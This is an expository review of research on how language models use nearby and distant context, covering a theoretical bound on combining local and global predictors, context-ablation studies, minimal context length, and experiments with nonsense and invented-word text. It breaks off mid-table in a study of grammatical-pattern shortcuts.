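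This step requires the loss to be an average over training examples. The paper's objective sums the losses, while ε is an average, so the difference between weights could grow with the amount of data unless λ grows too. The proof also omits a factor of 2 from the derivative of the squared weights, but this only makes the bound looser.

Each prediction uses two weights. In the worst case, both raise the score of one token by ε/λ and lower the scores of all the others by the same amount. The token's probability then changes by a factor of at most e^(4ε/λ), which leads to the final bound:

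|p(w | G, L) − product prediction for w| < e^(4ε/λ) − 1

### How much the bound rules out

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if e^(4ε/λ) is below 2, or equivalently if ε/λ is below about 0.17. The inequalities in the proof also imply that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 1 − e^(−4ε/λ). The last column shows this limit.

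| ε/λ | Bound on one probability | Limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 6.39 | 0.86 |

With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.5 and the bound is 6.39, which rules out nothing. A stronger penalty improves the bound, but it also pushes all the weights towards zero. The models then give every token nearly the same probability, so any two of them agree trivially. Bau and Andreas call their result weak in absolute terms.

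The bound can be vacuous even if each source predicts well on its own. Suppose that in training G₁ always appears with L₁ and G₂ always appears with L₂, that in both cases the next token is A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and that the penalty is very small. A single-source model learns log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of A, all from one feature. In the full model, three features are active in exactly the same examples, and the sum of their squared weights is smallest if they share the 2.20 equally, at 0.73 each.

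When the full model is given the new pair G₁, L₂, the pair feature contributes nothing, so the log-odds are 1.46 and A has a probability of 0.81. The product of the two single-source models gives A a probability of 0.99. The full model's scores still add exactly, but they differ from those the single-source models learned. A's weight for G₁ is 1.10 in the single-source model and 0.37 in the full one. By Lemma 1, ε/λ must therefore be at least 0.73, however small ε is, and the bound is above 17.

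### Exponents of one and exponents that sum to one

The proposition multiplies the two distributions with both exponents equal to 1, whereas in the mixture with a single weight the exponents sum to 1. The two formulas can give quite different predictions. Suppose A makes up 80% of all tokens and B 20%, and neither G nor L is informative, so both predictors give (0.8, 0.2). The mixture then also gives (0.8, 0.2), but the plain product gives (0.94, 0.06) because it counts the overall frequency of A twice.

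An identity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits a token's log-probability into its unigram log-probability plus a term for each context token, which measures what that token adds given the more recent ones. The unigram part appears once in this sum, but simply multiplying the local and global predictors counts it twice because each predictor already contains it.

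In the example with G₁ and L₂, the full model's answer of 0.81 corresponds to exponents of one third each, whereas exponents that sum to one would give 0.90. So a model may need smaller exponents than the proposition assigns, even if it satisfies the additive part of the proposition. Bau and Andreas fitted a more general formula that allows for this because it has two separate exponents.

### From fixed features to learned ones

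The indicator features are the main obstacle to applying the proof to real networks. Most sentence openings in the natural-language tests probably never occurred in training. In the log-linear model, the feature for such an opening would have a weight of zero, and the model would predict from the last token alone. The neural networks could still use the global context because they learn features that are shared between contexts, so a new opening can activate features learned from similar ones.

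The last layer of a neural language model has the log-linear form, since it computes scores from features and exponentiates them. But its features come from earlier layers that process the whole input, so the features of a new combination need not be the sum of the features of its parts. One could test whether the scores add, without estimating either predictor, by comparing two openings, two odd last words and two possible next tokens. If the scores add, changing the opening shifts the log-odds between the two next tokens by the same amount, whichever last word follows.

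Later theory somewhat relaxes the assumption of fixed indicators. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which in effect train only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so that a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Under this assumption, the output for an unseen pair is again a sum of one term for each component. With more than two components, smaller combinations seen in training also contribute. In text, familiar phrases inside an odd sentence might therefore add their own terms, and one local and one global term would only roughly describe the output.

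They also describe the loss of confidence in the example above, which they call a memorisation leak. Part of what the model learns goes into terms for whole pairs, and this part is missing when the pair is new. In one task, the model has to add the hidden values of two components, and its answers for new pairs are too small by a factor of

m = k · S / (1 + (k − 2) · S)

S measures how strongly the features represent each single component, and is at most 0.5 with two components. k is the number of values that each component takes in combination with all the others during training. At S = 0.4, the answers are two thirds of the correct sum when k = 1 and 91% when k = 5. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep vision networks, including transformers, that added the values of two images. They leave large language models to future work.

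One source can also displace the other. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pairs of images, a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either image alone was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. An equal split like the one in the example is therefore not guaranteed when one source is much simpler than the other.

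Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network moves from a simple feature to a complex one only when it has enough data for the better predictions to justify the extra complexity. This fits the suggestion that the English networks favoured the last token, the simpler clue, because they had too little training text. But the Finnish and Mandarin networks also had little text and favoured the global context, so lack of text cannot be the whole explanation.

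Transformers do not always add, either. In an experiment from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer had to report whether all of 20 bits were 1. In training, 0s appeared only among the first 15 bits, so a model with a separate weight for each position would have learned nothing about the last five. The transformer still answered correctly every time the 0 was among those five, presumably because it had learned one rule and applied it at every position. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) studied the related hypothesis that networks settle on the function with the simplest interactions that fits the training data. They found that this hypothesis can fail for transformers when the inputs are not binary. So adding is a reasonable first guess for how a network handles an unseen combination, but the features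 the network has learned can make it do something else.

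## How much context predictions use in ordinary text

After an out-of-place word, the predictions of the English networks of 2021 followed that word more closely than the sentence before it. The unusual input may not be the cause, because a network that predicts mostly from the last word in ordinary sentences would do the same. The experiment therefore needs a control that measures how much context a network uses when its input is normal. This measurement is also relevant to Proposition 1, whose proof assumes that the last token alone and the earlier tokens alone each predict almost as well as both together.

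### Removing parts of the context

Researchers usually study how much context a model uses through context ablation. They remove or alter part of the input and measure how much worse the predictions become. Truncating the input to its last n tokens shows how far back the useful information lies. Shuffling distant words shows how much their order matters, and deleting all words of one kind, such as prepositions, shows how much that kind contributes.

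Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, applied these methods to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates much like a GRU's. They trained it on 0.9 million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles or 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia, and altered the context only at test time. With only the last 150 tokens of news, or the last 250 of Wikipedia, perplexity was within about 1% of its value with unlimited context.

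The network used only the last 10 tokens to predict determiners, such as "the". Context beyond the last 50 tokens did not improve its predictions of words that occur at least 800 times in the training text, while its predictions of rarer words improved with more than 200 tokens of context.

Word order mattered over a shorter range than the words themselves. Shuffling the most recent 20 tokens hurt predictions a lot, but shuffling a 20-token stretch further back hurt them very little. Shuffling everything beyond the last 50 tokens had no effect, but replacing those tokens with random text did, so the network used the distant words as a rough guide to the topic. Content words mattered most. Deleting all content words except those in the last five tokens raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for deleting the same number of words at random.

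### Why altered text is unfamiliar too

Keeping only the nouns of "The minister opened the new bridge on Monday" leaves "minister bridge Monday", and hardly any training text looks like that. A test-time ablation therefore does two things at once, because it removes information and also gives the model out-of-distribution input. The rise in loss is the sum of the two effects:

L(original, altered) − L(original, full) = [L(retrained, altered) − L(original, full)] + [L(original, altered) − L(retrained, altered)]

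Here L(original, altered) is the loss of the original model on altered text, and "retrained" means a new model trained on text altered in the same way. The first bracket is the increase in loss due to missing information, which no amount of training can remove, and the second is the increase due to unfamiliar input. Suppose the original model's loss is 4.0 with the full context and 4.5 with the altered one, and a retrained model's loss on the altered text is 4.1. Missing information then accounts for 0.1 of the increase, and unfamiliarity accounts for the other 0.4. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore describe their measured losses as upper bounds, since the losses would probably be lower if the network had trained on altered text.

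Truncation causes less of this problem than deletion, because training also includes short contexts. Nguyen, for instance, cut the training text into sequences of 2,048 tokens, most of which begin in the middle of a story or article. But each sequence contains only one prediction from a single token, compared with hundreds from long contexts. Nguyen gave single tokens to a normally trained transformer and to one that had only ever used one token of context. The second model's predictions were much closer to the bigram frequencies, although both models were trained on the same stories.

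### Training a new model on the altered text

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, removed the cost of unfamiliarity by training a separate model for each alteration. Their models had the architecture of GPT-2, an early large transformer, and learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each input began with a block of 512 tokens, which they altered, followed by up to 512 tokens of intact text. They then calculated how much of the block's benefit the alteration destroyed:

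share lost = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

L_none is the loss of a model that never receives the block. A share of 0 means the altered block is as useful as the original, and a share of 1 means it is useless. The mid-range column covers predictions in the first 256 tokens after the block, and the long-range column covers the next 256.

| Change to the distant block | Share lost, mid-range | Share lost, long-range |
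|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups across the block | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace the block with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Unlike the LSTM, the transformers benefited from word order hundreds of tokens back. Shuffling whole sentences did little harm, so most of that benefit came from which words are near each other. The last row suggests that topic alone is not enough, because earlier text from the same document usually shares the topic, but using it lost more than half of the benefit.

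Deleting words often caused little loss. In the mid-range, the loss was 20% when only nouns were kept and 13% when nouns and verbs were kept. In the long range, a model that received only content words predicted better than one that received every word. Deleting words cannot add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text reduced overfitting.

These are shares of a small benefit, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Removing 84% of that benefit therefore raises perplexity by roughly 3.5%. Most predictions also had plenty of intact text just before them, so the experiment shows little about how a transformer uses the earlier words of the current sentence.

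O'Connor and Andreas also applied the alterations only at test time, to a model trained on text that was intact except for random blanks in the context. The blanks were there so that those left by deletion would not be new to the model. Shuffling words within three-word groups, or shuffling the groups themselves, did fairly little harm to its predictions. Deletions did far more, including some that retraining had shown to remove little information. Most of the harm from those deletions therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with the altered text.

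Retraining is the right way to find out what information a context contains. It does not show how an existing model handles strange input, because that input is no longer out of distribution for the retrained model. The experiments on surprising contexts therefore had to use networks trained on normal text.

### The shortest context that is enough

The models in these two studies are small by current standards. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B. For each position in a text, they looked for the minimal context length, which is the shortest run of final tokens that satisfies two conditions:

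1. The model's most likely next token is the one that actually follows in the text.
2. Its probability is at least 0.2 higher than that of the second most likely token.

Suppose the story so far ends with "She waved to her" and the next word is "neighbour". Given the last 32 tokens, the model might rank "friend" first. Given the last 48, it might rank "neighbour" first with a probability of 0.35, against 0.25 for "friend", but that lead of 0.1 is too small. If the lead grows to 0.3 with the last 64 tokens, and that is large enough, the minimal context length is 64.

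Vakilian and colleagues used short documents (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles, cut to 1,000 tokens) and long ones (government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens). They took 100 positions from each of 100 documents per collection and kept only those where the model's prediction was correct and confident. For each position, they started with the last 32 tokens and lengthened the window in steps of 16 tokens for short documents and 64 for long ones. To shorten the context, they blocked attention to the earlier tokens, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions in the document.

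Most positions needed very little context. In their summary, Vakilian and colleagues report that 75–80% of positions needed at most 96 tokens, but where they discuss the results they give about 80–90%. Above the smallest window, the number of positions that need x tokens of context falls roughly in proportion to x^(−b). For short documents, b is between 2 and 2.5, so doubling x divides the number of positions by between 4 and 5.7. For long documents, b is between 1.5 and 2, so the number falls more slowly, but most positions still need only a short context. The pattern also held for smaller Llama models, computer code, and medical and mathematical texts.

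The result also held in eight languages. For Wikipedia articles, b was 2.63 in English, the highest of the eight, and 2.35 in Chinese. English text therefore seems to need slightly less context from far back. This fits the 2021 experiment, where the English networks preferred the last word more strongly than the Mandarin ones, a difference that remains unexplained. But the difference in b is small, and the smallest window of 32 tokens is longer than most of the sentence openings tested in 2021.

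The result is weaker if the whole next-token distribution has to match, not just the top choice. Vakilian and colleagues also measured the shortest context that gives a distribution close to the one from the full context. They compared distributions by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Text | Context allowed | Correct and confident top choice | Distribution close to the full-context one |
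|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | Last 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles | Last 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia | Last 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

In well over half of the cases, text further back still changed the distribution noticeably. For example, it might have moved probability from one plausible alternative to another while leaving the same token on top. The last column is the better comparison for the surprising-context experiments because total variation distance, like the measure in that column, covers the whole distribution.

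### Detecting when distant context matters

The same comparison can identify the positions where distant text matters. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the last 32 tokens and once from the full input. Vakilian and colleagues reduce each distribution to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, then calculate the distance between the two. They classify a position as needing long context if this distance is above a threshold, such as 0.6. The method does not require the true next token, so it also works while a model is writing new text.

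They first checked it on cases with a known answer. They put a six-digit number into a document and ended the document with a phrase that the number should follow. The distances were consistently higher when the number was far back than when it was within the last 32 tokens.

Ordinary text required another way to decide which positions truly depend on distant context. One criterion was that the model gives the actual next token a probability of at least 0.37 when it sees the full input, and that this is more than 7.4 times the probability it gives when it sees only the last 32 tokens. The detector found 80–90% of these positions and wrongly flagged no more than 5–10% of the others. The criterion and the detector agree partly because they compare the same two predictions.

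One test of a detector for long-context positions used the Mistral model on 5,000 positions in government reports. At the best threshold, 0.55, the detector correctly flagged 95.4% of the long-context positions and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the rest, yet only 29.6% of the flagged positions were long-context ones. These figures imply that only about 5% of all positions needed long context by this criterion, which explains why most flags were wrong even though the detector wrongly flagged a small share of the other positions.

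Vakilian and colleagues argue that training on text with so few long-range cases biases models towards short context. To counter this, they boosted tokens whose probability rose by more than 0.05 with the full input, but only at positions that the detector flagged. On questions about stories, this increased the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, from 24.0 to 32.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 33.6 to 38.5 for Qwen2 7B. The gains are consistent with such a bias but do not prove it. The boosted tokens were often likely already, so boosting them also made the output less random, which alone can help with questions that have one short answer.

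### Matching predictions to n-gram rules

Ablation shows how much context a prediction needs but not how the prediction depends on it. Nguyen's n-gram rules give some evidence on that. One held-out story contains the words "Roxy loved to climb". After "loved to", the transformer's top prediction was "play". The closest rule finds each place in the training stories where a full stop is followed by any word in place of "Roxy" and then "loved to", and counts what comes next. Its top prediction is also "play".

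With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules of this kind. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's, measured by total variation distance. A stricter comparison used a single backoff rule, which always takes the longest run of final tokens that occurs in the training text. The TinyStories model had 160 million parameters and the Wikipedia model had 1.4 billion. The percentages show how often the rule's top prediction matched the transformer's on held-out text.

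| Text | Rule | 1 token | 3 tokens | 7 tokens | Average distance at 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Fixed backoff rule | 30.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% | 0.466 |
| TinyStories | Best unbroken run of final tokens | 30.0% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 0.381 |
| TinyStories | Best of all the rules | 30.0% | 54.3% | 78.0% | 0.274 |
| Wikipedia | Fixed backoff rule | 24.3% | 42.9% | 43.9% | 0.600 |
| Wikipedia | Best unbroken run of final tokens | 24.3% | 46.9% | 52.8% | 0.483 |
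| Wikipedia | Best of all the rules | 24.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 0.388 |

If the rule is instead chosen based on the largest difference in any single token's probability, the best figures rise slightly, to 78.9% for TinyStories and 67.7% for Wikipedia.

The figures for the best rule benefit from hindsight, because the rule is chosen after the transformer's prediction is known. If the list contained one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting that token with certainty, some rule would always match the transformer's first choice, but this agreement would be meaningless. Nguyen points out that such a list could be detected from the distances. If a transformer splits its probability equally between two tokens, a rule that predicts either one with certainty is 0.5 away from it. In the experiment, the average distance fell as the rules became richer, so the better agreement is not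 just the result of having more rules to choose from.

Matching a rule to a prediction after the fact can therefore show that the prediction resembles some simple statistic of the training text, but not that the transformer computes that statistic or which rule will fit the next context. This is why Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. The backoff rule makes predictions in advance, but it agrees with the transformer much less often. On Wikipedia, it also stops improving beyond about four tokens of context, probably because few longer sequences recur in the training text. Bau and Andreas fitted mixtures that lie between the two, since they used hindsight to set the weights but not to fit each context separately.

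The one-token column provides the control for the 2021 experiment, because a backoff rule with one token of context is the local predictor. On ordinary text, its average distance from the transformer was 0.738 for TinyStories and 0.768 for Wikipedia, which correspond to accuracies of only 0.26 and 0.23 on the scale that Bau and Andreas use. Transformers do not normally predict from the last word alone, so if the local predictor fit well after an impossible word, that would be a change in behaviour rather than a habit carried over from ordinary text. The comparison is indirect, since the 2021 networks were smaller and trained on far less text. A direct comparison would measure the local predictor's distance from one network in both ordinary and surprising contexts.

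The local predictor seems to get slightly worse as models grow. When Nguyen trained models of three sizes for one pass over Wikipedia, the local predictor's distance rose from 0.737 at 160 million parameters to 0.768 at 1.4 billion, while the distance of the best seven-token rule fell from 0.397 to 0.388. Overtraining can also weaken a model's use of short contexts. After too many passes over TinyStories, the largest model's loss kept falling on the full training text but rose when it received only a few tokens of that text. Nguyen interprets this as the model memorising long passages and capturing the statistics of shorter ones less well. Such a model would have weaker short-context statistics to use when a long context is unfamiliar.

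### Whether each source predicts well alone

In their introduction, Bau and Andreas say that Proposition 1 requires local and global features to be "individually predictive". The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that either kind of feature alone predicts almost as well as both together. Minimal context length seems to partly support this assumption for local features, since a short final stretch of text is usually enough to predict the next token.

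One limitation is that the measure covers only tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently. Nguyen's Wikipedia model ranked the right token first only 54.9% of the time. If half of all tokens passed the filter and 78% of those needed at most 64 tokens of context, the finding would cover 39% of the text. The assumption is about all of the text, including the many places where several continuations are possible and the model is unsure.

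"Local" also has a different meaning here. When the proof is applied to surprising contexts, the local source is one token. The smallest window that Vakilian and colleagues used to measure minimal context length was 32 tokens. An English news sentence has about 25 tokens, and cutting it at a random point leaves about 12 before the cut on average. In most of the 2021 test contexts, the odd word and the entire global context would therefore fit inside this window, so minimal context length cannot separate the two sources. When the local source is a single token, Nguyen's distances of about 0.75 are evidence against the assumption.

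The global half remains largely untested. Testing it would require removing only the last token from ordinary text and measuring how much the predictions change, but these ablation studies either left the nearest tokens in place or altered them together with others. Some of Nguyen's rules average over the last token, but the published figures do not report them separately.

The assumption is more plausible for longer stretches of text, because ordinary text repeats itself. A story about a dentist keeps mentioning teeth, so the last paragraph often supports the same predictions as the page before it. Removing either one then barely affects the predictions, so a small effect from an ablation does not prove that the model ignores what was removed.

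## Sentences made of invented words

Nearby and distant text usually give overlapping clues about the next token, and invented words remove much of that overlap. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) quotes an example from a 1903 essay by the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham, "The gostak distims the doshes." Only "the" is familiar, but a reader can tell from the word order and endings that there are several doshes and that a gostak can distim them. A local predictor gets little help from "doshes", because the word has no usual continuations. The tokeniser splits it into familiar pieces, but the usual continuations of those pieces come from other words. To make a specific prediction, a model therefore has to use the grammar and, in a longer passage, how the sentences fit together.

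### Agreement in meaningless sentences

An early version of this test used real words in meaningless combinations. An English verb agrees with its subject, so "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park" should continue with "bark", not "barks". *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out that a model could get this right without any grammar, because "dogs" is the only noun in the sentence that names something that barks.

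Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this clue by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. They left words such as "the" and "for" in place, so "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network is given everything before the last word and is correct if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". At least three words separate the two that have to agree.

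They trained LSTMs, the type of recurrent network that Khandelwal and colleagues used, on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. Each table cell shows the percentage of correct choices, first for the original sentences and then for the meaningless ones.

| Predictor | English | Italian | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall word frequency | 65.9 / 42.5 | 54.6 / 54.1 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
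| Counts of five-word sequences | 63.4 / 43.4 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM with a five-word window | 70.2 / 58.2 | 81.8 / 78.0 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM with the full context | 81.0 / 74.1 | 92.1 / 85.5 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

On meaningless sentences, a model based on five-word counts does about as badly as one that uses only word frequency. The LSTMs do much better, and they do best with the full context, so they use grammatical information from outside the five-word window. Italian speakers also made more errors on the meaningless sentences, choosing the right form in 88.4% of them compared with 94.5% of the originals, so some of the errors come from the sentences themselves. The network scored only two or three points lower than the speakers on each set.

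In English, accuracy fell moderately overall, from 81.0% to 74.1%, but the change depended on the construction. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause stood between subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when two verbs shared a subject. It rose because the random words removed ambiguities such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" is also possible. The English test had only 41 original sentences, so the figures for each construction are imprecise, but meaning seems to have helped more with the first construction than one would infer from the average.

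This test compares only two words out of a vocabulary of 50,000. Gulordava and colleagues note that neither form was ever the network's top prediction in a meaningless sentence, and that the top predictions were plausible frequent words. A randomly chosen verb was very unlikely to come first, so this result does not show that the network fell back on overall word frequency. But it also does not show how much of the rest of the distribution followed the grammar.

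Random real words can also make sense by accident. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026), people rated sentences from five collections of supposedly implausible or nonsensical text, and judged only 45.5% of them purely nonsensical. The share fell to 24.5% when they first read a context written by a language model. For example, "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" made sense after a description of lightning flashing over a picture. The same could happen with Gulordava's sentences, which were not among those rated. Invented words largely avoid the problem because they have no meanings to combine.

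### Translating invented words back into English

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of whole passages with invented ones. The title refers to "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Their program changed the stem of each content word but kept its ending, so "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill".

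The program kept punctuation, capital letters, numerals and a standard list of function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. Within a passage, it always replaced a given word with the same invented one. Lupyan and Yang chose invented words that resemble few English words, and the program assigned them at random, so their form carried no information about the originals.

They did this to 150 passages averaging 557 tokens, 50 each from podcast transcripts, film and television scripts, and fiction. They then asked GPT-5.1 to translate each passage back into ordinary English. They told it to ignore any resemblance to real words and to commit to specific translations instead of writing "something" or "someone".

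Lupyan and Yang scored each translation by using a separate model to convert it and the original into vectors, then measuring how similar the vectors were. The similarity averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Because texts of the same genre are already somewhat similar, they also compared each translation with a different original from its genre, which gave a baseline of 0.43. The translations therefore contained information specific to their own originals. Podcast transcripts were harder to translate than scripts and fiction.

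An average of 0.59 is hard to interpret further. Lupyan and Yang report that the measure works well for scores below 0.3 or above 0.7, but that between these values a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details. Most of the evidence for accurate recovery therefore comes from individual examples. Gemini models translated this one, which comes from a passage about American law.

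| Version | First sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | In the United States, federal law has priority over any particular state's law. |
| Invented words | In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint. |
| Translation | In the United States, federal law has supremacy over any conflicting state law. |
| All content words replaced with BLANK | In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK. |
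| Translation | In the United States, federal law has precedence over any state government's authority. |

The first sentence alone is hardly enough for such a translation. The rest of the passage describes what happens when a "strith phlaint" conflicts with a "sprarb phlaint", which narrows down what the two kinds of "phlaint" could be.

### Which clues the model needs

Lupyan and Yang directly tested the effect of context by having models translate some passages one sentence at a time, with more of the passage available at each step. The translations became more similar to the original as the context grew. For one sentence about a mare grazing on a hillside, similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.64 when the model had a longer stretch of the passage, even though the added text was also full of invented words.

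They also removed further clues from the 150 passages in five ways:

- replacing auxiliary verbs, such as "can" and "is", with invented words as well
- replacing both auxiliary verbs and prepositions
- removing capital letters and numerals
- removing all punctuation except full stops
- replacing every content word with BLANK

The first four changes made the translations significantly worse. Passages with a larger share of function words were also easier to translate. Both results suggest that the model relies on function words and conventions of writing that are easy to overlook.

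Replacing every content word with BLANK instead of an invented word did not change the average score, but scores varied more. The model could no longer recover some passages, and it recovered others much better. The unchanged average is surprising because BLANK hides which words are repeated, and the model translated invented words better when they occurred more often in a passage. One possible explanation, which Lupyan and Yang did not test, is that the pieces of invented words mislead the model by suggesting unrelated words, whereas BLANK is an ordinary way to mark a gap, as in language exercises.

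The original word's frequency in English predicted a correct translation better than its frequency in the passage. The best-translated words included "think", "know", "want" and "tell". A model that defaults to common words when its prediction is uncertain would produce the same result, because common words are right more often. These translations may therefore depend on the unigram distribution as well as the structure of the passage.

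### Structure, subject matter or memory

A model could also do well by recognising a text it had memorised. The highest score, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, and only texts from the training data were recovered perfectly. The model still has to use some structure to identify the novel from its function words and punctuation, but it can then reproduce the words from memory instead of inferring them.

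Lupyan and Yang tested how much memorisation matters by comparing nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in the training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. Average similarity was 0.69 for the passages from training sources and 0.61 for those from essays, and the difference was not statistically significant. The reported t of 0.11 and p of 0.75 are inconsistent, since that t would give a p of about 0.9, but neither value is close to significance.

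Nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of memory. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.2/√9, or about 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.23. The upper end is larger than the 0.16 gap between the translations and the baseline in the main experiment.

The essays show that a model can recover a text it has never seen. One essay scored 0.92, while the Wikipedia passage on the same topic scored 0.54. But a new text can be about a familiar subject. The essay described a film with a character called Chow Mo-wan. The program had changed his name to "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", but the model translated it as "Chow". It could not have worked out that name from grammar alone, so it had probably recognised the film from its plot.

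Posts about recent events are a better test, because neither the text nor the event can be in the training data. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an altered sports report on the day it appeared. The model turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which is almost exactly right. The numbers, which the program had kept, probably helped the model identify American football. But it named the wrong teams, and it changed the player's years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth".

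In another new post, someone asked whether a kind of Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about the safety of the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the experimenters restored the word "Netherlands", the model produced a question about Dutch smoked beef instead. The model had recovered from the structure that a shopper was unsure about a food, and it filled in details that its general knowledge made likely.

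The legal passage shows the same pattern. Its original example was labels on hearing aids, which no model recovered in any of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's tests. The translations mention cigarette labels instead, which are more familiar. They take this as evidence that the models reconstruct the passage rather than retrieve it. Together, the examples support a mixed account, in which structure narrows down the situation and knowledge from training supplies the most typical details. Memory of the exact text explains the perfect recoveries but not the recognisable translations of new posts.

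### From translation to next-token prediction

Translating a passage with invented words is a different task from predicting its next token. Lupyan and Yang report that base models cannot do it at all, post-trained models without reasoning do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. Reasoning models are post-trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can propose a meaning for one word, check it against another sentence and revise it. They also read the whole passage before translating any of it, whereas a model predicting the next token can use only the text so far.

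A base model may fail to recover the original words of a sentence made of invented words even if its predictions use the sentence's structure. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give the example "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a model with access to the surrounding passage translated as "He dragged a spare chair" (the original was "He dragged a second chair"). But after "He dwushed a ghanc", the most likely next word is another invented one, because the text has been full of them. A base model that gives "chair" a low probability is therefore predicting well, even if it has worked out that a piece of furniture belongs there.

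Gulordava's method would be a more direct test. A model that follows the grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The doshes near the gostak", even though the singular "gostak" is closer to the verb. This test needs no instructions or translation, so it would work equally well for base models.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard et al., 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how much instructions can matter. Models received prompts containing a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, while another described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If unusual strings in the input simply led to more of them in the output, both prompts should have had a similar effect.

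In GPT-4o's stories, the listed pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 56.6% after the second. The model used the same strings differently depending on their role in the prompt. A third prompt without the list gave a median of zero, so the first prompt still had a small effect. The two prompts with the list did not give reliably different results for the one base model, a version of Llama. This may only be because that model does not follow instructions well, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can use global context.

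### When sentence structure misleads

Models can also make errors by following the structure of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model associates a grammatical pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech, with a subject. They gave post-trained OLMo 2 models further training on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, with a different pattern for each kind of fact. For instance, the examples said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The researchers kept the wording vague so that its meaning would not reveal the kind of fact.

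They then changed the wording and measured how often the models still gave the right answer.

| Test wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Random words, same pattern | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
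| Wording used for another kind of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

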